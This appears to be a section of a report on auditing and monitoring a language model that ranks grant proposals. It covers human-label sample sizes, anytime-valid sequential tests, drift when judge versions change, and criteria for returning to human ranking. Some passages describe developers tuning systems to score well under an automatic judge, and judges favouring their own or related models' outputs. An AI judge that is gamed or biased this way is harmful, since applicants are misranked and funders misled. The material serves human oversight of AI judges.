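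The test also predates any attempt by developers to score well on AutoEval. The makers of the tested chatbots were trying to win human votes, but future developers may tune their products to the reward model. The human votes also measure what Arena's users like, which may not be what a hospital or law firm needs.

Arena's approach is still safer than No More Marking's, because people eventually check every chatbot's score, whereas No More Marking's pupils keep a score based mostly on AI judgments.

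### What the funder can afford to claim

The next table shows how many expert comparisons each claim requires, counting two single readings as one comparison. The figures assume random samples, and those for clean checks apply only if the experts find no errors.

| Claim | Human labels needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong on about 16% of pairs, give or take 5 points | 206 comparisons | Report a wider margin |
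| The same, give or take 3 points | 574 comparisons | Settle for the 4-point margin that 300 comparisons give |
| The model agrees with experts at most 5 points less than they agree with each other | 334 pairs read twice (668 comparisons) | Use a 7.5-point margin, or let the model only draw up a shortlist |
| The model passes the alternative annotator test | 100 pairs read by three experts (300 comparisons) | Keep the experts and use the model as an extra opinion |
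| Gross errors affect at most 1% of pairs | 299 clean comparisons | Have staff check for damaged files and conflicts with earlier reviews |
| At most nine of the 360 rejections are wrong | 100 clean readings (50 comparisons) | Have an expert read every rejected proposal (180 comparisons) |
| The model leans toward AI-assisted proposals by at most 10 points, or against them | About 275 mixed pairs | Let experts decide between assisted and unassisted proposals near the cutoff |
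| The 40th proposal is better than the 41st | More than 385 comparisons | Draw lots |

Some labels can support more than one claim. For example, the 100 pairs for the alternative annotator test also give an estimate of the error rate. But the funder should choose its main claim before the experts start labeling. If it tests every claim and reports whichever ones pass, its real chance of making a false claim will be well above 5%.

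### Stopping early

If the first 100 comparisons go very well, the funder may want to skip the other 200. But running an ordinary test after every batch and stopping when the result is significant produces too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced looks at the data, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

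One solution is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets against the claim they hope to disprove. If that claim is true, the bets can't raise the score on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every comparison and stop at any time.

Suppose the funder would accept the model if its error rate is below 25%, and hopes that it is about 16%. The rule is:

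1. Fix both rates in advance and put the pairs in random order.
2. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 0.84/0.75 = 1.12 each time the expert agrees with the model, and by 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 each time the expert disagrees.
3. If the score reaches 20, stop and conclude that the error rate is below 25%.
4. If the score falls to 1/20, stop and conclude that the error rate is above 16%.
5. If neither happens within 300 comparisons, report that the result is inconclusive.

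Twenty-seven agreements in a row would be enough to accept the model. If the true error rate is 16%, the score reaches 20 after about 130 comparisons on average, so the funder would usually save more than half its budget. Each of the two conclusions has at most a 5% chance of being a false alarm.

This rule only shows which side of a limit the error rate is on. A funder that wants an estimate needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true error rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* builds such intervals from model judgments and human labels together. The auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same number of labels.

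If the model fails and the funder changes the prompt, the second audit needs new pairs, because the funder used the old ones to choose the new prompt. The funder also has to divide the 5% between the two attempts. At 2.5% each, showing that gross errors affect at most 1% of pairs takes 368 clean comparisons per attempt instead of 299.

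## Keeping the check valid once the model ranking is in use

A passed audit covers one version of the model, one set of items and one group of human judges. If the funder uses the same ranker next year, the result may no longer hold. The company behind the model may have updated it, applicants may propose new kinds of experiments or have learned what the model rewards, or experts may have changed their minds about what makes a strong proposal.

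### When the judge changes

Updating the model can change who gets funded even if the proposals and the prompt stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same few hundred machine-learning proposals, then compared each version's top 30%.

| Update | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over rerunning one version |
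|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because the models' scores vary from run to run. Even rerunning the same Qwen version would have changed about 25% of the selection.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% was close to arbitrary. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so anyone who read only the comments would have missed the problem. The same version did not have this problem when scoring code reviews. The other two updates separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors did, so a changed selection can also be an improvement.

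Zhang and Yang recommend responding to a new model version according to how it changes the scores. If the scores only move up or down together, the auditor can recalibrate them, though a funder that always picks the top 40 doesn't need to. If the order changes by more than it does between reruns, the auditor should rescore everything or keep the old version. If most items get the same score, the new version is unusable. About 200 calls on 48 test proposals are usually enough to tell these cases apart, but such a small set can understate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the pass-or-fail result changed for 12.5% of the test proposals and 33% of the larger pool.

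Newer versions of a model don't reliably agree more with people. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran the UMBRELA prompt on successive versions of several models. On passages from 2019, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as the human assessor 56% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 36%. The correlation with the human grades fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests the newer model mainly used the scale differently. An update that improves overall accuracy can also introduce new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages the older version had graded correctly.

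Essay scoring shows the same unpredictability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares five pairs of model versions and finds that the newer version was either more severe or less severe than the older one in every pair. Agreement with human markers clearly rose in two pairs and clearly fell in two.

### New items and new standards

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used answers from older, weaker models to train judges to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, every judge did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers improved the judges, so outdated training was at least part of the cause, though strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.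 Commercial models that haven't been trained for the task may be less affected, but the funder can't assume so.

In 2025, TREC changed its queries from short searches to descriptions several sentences long and repeated its comparison of human and automatic judgments. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic ranking of the 46 search runs still followed the human one closely. On the main measure, the two rankings had the same ten runs in the top ten and the same runs in first and second place. But they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs within the top ten differently, a tau of 0.51. People judged only 22 queries, so some of those reversals are probably noise. The organisers had also changed the prompt and the models, so this good result comes from a new audit and doesn't show that they could have relied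 on the 2024 audit instead.

Changes in human standards are harder to track because the audit measures the model against those standards. The funder can have experts re-judge some pairs from the first audit without seeing the old verdicts. If two experts originally agreed on 82% of pairs and today's experts match the old verdicts on only 65%, the standard has probably changed.

### When the ranked adapt to the judge

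Clarke and Dietz give two demonstrations from TREC 2024 of what can happen when developers know how the judge works. In the first, a team designed the run mentioned earlier to suit an automatic judge, and it placed 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human judges.

One such run hardly affects the overall correlation, so Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone adapted. They used UMBRELA's labels to reorder every system's results, then evaluated the reordered results with the same labels. Tau with the human ranking fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and to −0.40 among the top five. Five systems form only ten pairs, and a random order would have a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. The judge therefore ranked the top five no better than chance, but this result is not strong evidence that it tends to reverse their order.

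Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's labels, which left little room to tell them apart. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments.

Yet the reordering also consistently improved the systems' results by human judgment. In the actual competition, a run that used an LLM to reorder the organisers' baseline rose from 9th to 4th place under the human assessors. Some adaptation to a judge is real progress, so an auditor shouldn't treat every rise in the judge's scores as cheating. But the judge's scores can't be used to measure how much of the rise is real, because they are near perfect either way.

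The simulation is a severe case because every system used the evaluator's exact labels. Developers would usually have only an approximation of them, although anyone can run UMBRELA.

Circularity can also arise unintentionally. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used each of eight models that reorder search results to judge all eight. Each model tended to put its own results first, as we would expect when the same scores determine both the order and the judgement. The judges also favoured other models from their own family, which is more worrying because those models' rankings did not come from the judge's scores.

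The funder can check whether applicants have adapted to the model by pairing some of last year's proposals with new ones in this year's checks. If the model ranks the newer proposal higher in 65% of these pairs and the experts do so in only 50%, applicants may have learned to write proposals that the model ranks highly. If both rank the newer proposal higher in 65% of the pairs, the proposals have probably improved.

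### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small model, called a student, on text that a larger model wrote. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a student's answers because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training text. Unlike in ordinary self-preference, the judge wrote none of the answers.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of the same small model, each on 30,000 answers from one larger model (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3). The larger models then judged contests between these "students". The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If two students are evenly matched, a score of 24% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives it about 38%.

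The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that supplied the training text:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model trained from the other | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from GPT-4o and Gemini students. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama students, so leakage doesn't affect every pair. The main experiment had no human votes, so it shows that the judges differ but not whose judgments are closer to people's.

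A little evidence comes from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

Asking the judge whether it recognises a student's writing doesn't help, because the judges did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. A small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini students. In a separate test with human labels, adjusting the judge's scores on a held-out set reduced a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the prompt did not help.

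Preference leakage could undermine one of the funder's earlier checks, because applicants may say that they used another company's writing tool without knowing that its developer trained it on text from the model that now ranks them. Li and colleagues didn't study proposals, so the size of this effect is unknown. Choosing an unrelated judge should reduce the risk where the relationships are known. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) finds that combining a judge from a different model family with checks against source documents protected its automatic report-evaluation method from circularity. Human checks are still necessary because developers rarely disclose their training data.

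### A monitoring routine

The funder can watch for all these changes with four regular checks:

1. **Random human checks.** In every round, experts compare a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. The funder draws the pairs after the model has finished its ranking and keeps doing so even when nothing seems wrong.
2. **An anchor set.** The funder keeps the expert comparisons from the first audit and has every new model version judge the same pairs. At half a cent each, 300 pairs cost $1.50. It should count changed verdicts as well as overall agreement, because a version that corrects 25 mistakes and makes 25 new ones has the same agreement rate but a different ranking.
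3. **Separate records.** The funder tracks AI-assisted proposals, major subjects and the region near the cutoff separately.
4. **A sequential test.** The funder sets an alarm level in advance and updates the test after every human check.

The anchor set helps identify the cause of a problem. Its old proposals and their human labels stay fixed, so a clear change in the model's verdicts on them must come from the model or its settings. If those verdicts stay the same but the model does worse on new proposals, either the proposals or the experts have changed.

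*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested anchors on a simulated stream of chatbot answers in which one Gemini model replaced another as judge without notice. The new judge's average scores differed from the old judge's by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored after every five answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. On a second dataset, the larger set-up detected the change in 83% of runs. Companies can update a model without announcing it, so the funder should also re-run its anchors on a schedule.

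Separate records matter because an average can hide a local problem. When Li made answers worse on a single topic, a monitor that tracked each topic detected a mild decline, but one that pooled all topics never did. Each extra record adds a chance of a false alarm, so the funder has to divide its alarm level among them. The region near the cutoff also needs its own reference rate, because experts would reject even a perfect ranker's verdict on over 40% of the closest pairs. A 20% limit there would set off an alarm almost immediately.

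### An alarm for the funder

The first audit estimated the model's error rate at 16%, give or take four points, so the funder sets 20% as the highest rate it will accept. Next year, experts check a random 144 (1%) of the 14,400 pairs across the cutoff. The funder uses the same kind of betting score as before, but now bets that the error rate has risen to 30%.

The score starts at 1. Each disagreement between the expert and the model multiplies it by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 20. After 40 comparisons with 16 disagreements, for example, the score is

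1.5¹⁶ × 0.875²⁴ = 26.6

and the alarm has gone off. With 15 disagreements, the score would be 15.5, and the checks would continue. Staff can use a table instead of calculating the score:

| Comparisons so far | Disagreements that set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11 |
| 40 | 16 |
| 80 | 26 |
| 120 | 36 |
| 144 | 42 |

If the error rate is still 20% or less, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the round is at most 1 in 20. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that this kind of guarantee holds even if the cases aren't independent, as long as the chance of an error never exceeds the reference rate, regardless of earlier results. It also averages the bets over many possible error rates, so the auditor doesn't have to pick one. By contrast, Li found that repeating an ordinary test after every observation gave false alarms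 in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

If the error rate rises to 40%, the alarm goes off after about 40 comparisons on average. If it rises to 30%, the alarm goes off within the 144 comparisons about three-quarters of the time, and if it rises to 25%, only about a quarter of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence against a small rise in the error rate, so the funder should also report the error rate from the 144 pairs, which has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

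The funder should restart the score at 1 in each round and after each model update. Otherwise, a low score from earlier comparisons delays the alarm. After 100 comparisons with 16 disagreements, the score is below 0.01, and a later rise to a 30% error rate would take about 280 more comparisons to detect, instead of 110 with a restart. But each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 5% over four rounds, the funder would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 80.

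### When to return to human ranking

The experts should finish their checks before the funder announces any grants, so that it can still act on an alarm. The funder should go back to human ranking in any of these cases:

- **The main alarm goes off.** Experts rank that round's proposals while the funder looks for the cause.
- **An update changes the order and nobody has audited the new version.** The funder can keep using the old version if it is still available. If not, people take over.
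- **The model leans for or against a group by more than the funder's limit.** If the group is small, experts can compare its proposals with the others around the cutoff. If it is large, the bias affects the whole list.
- **The model increasingly prefers new proposals to old ones and the experts don't.** This suggests that applicants have adapted to the model in ways that don't make their proposals better.
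- **The funder can no longer pay for the random checks.** It would then have no way of noticing the other problems, apart from changes in the model itself.

A change in the experts' standards can set off an alarm even when the model works exactly as before. The funder should still stop using the ranking, because it no longer matches the judgment it was meant to replace. Before using a model again, the funder needs a new audit with new pairs.
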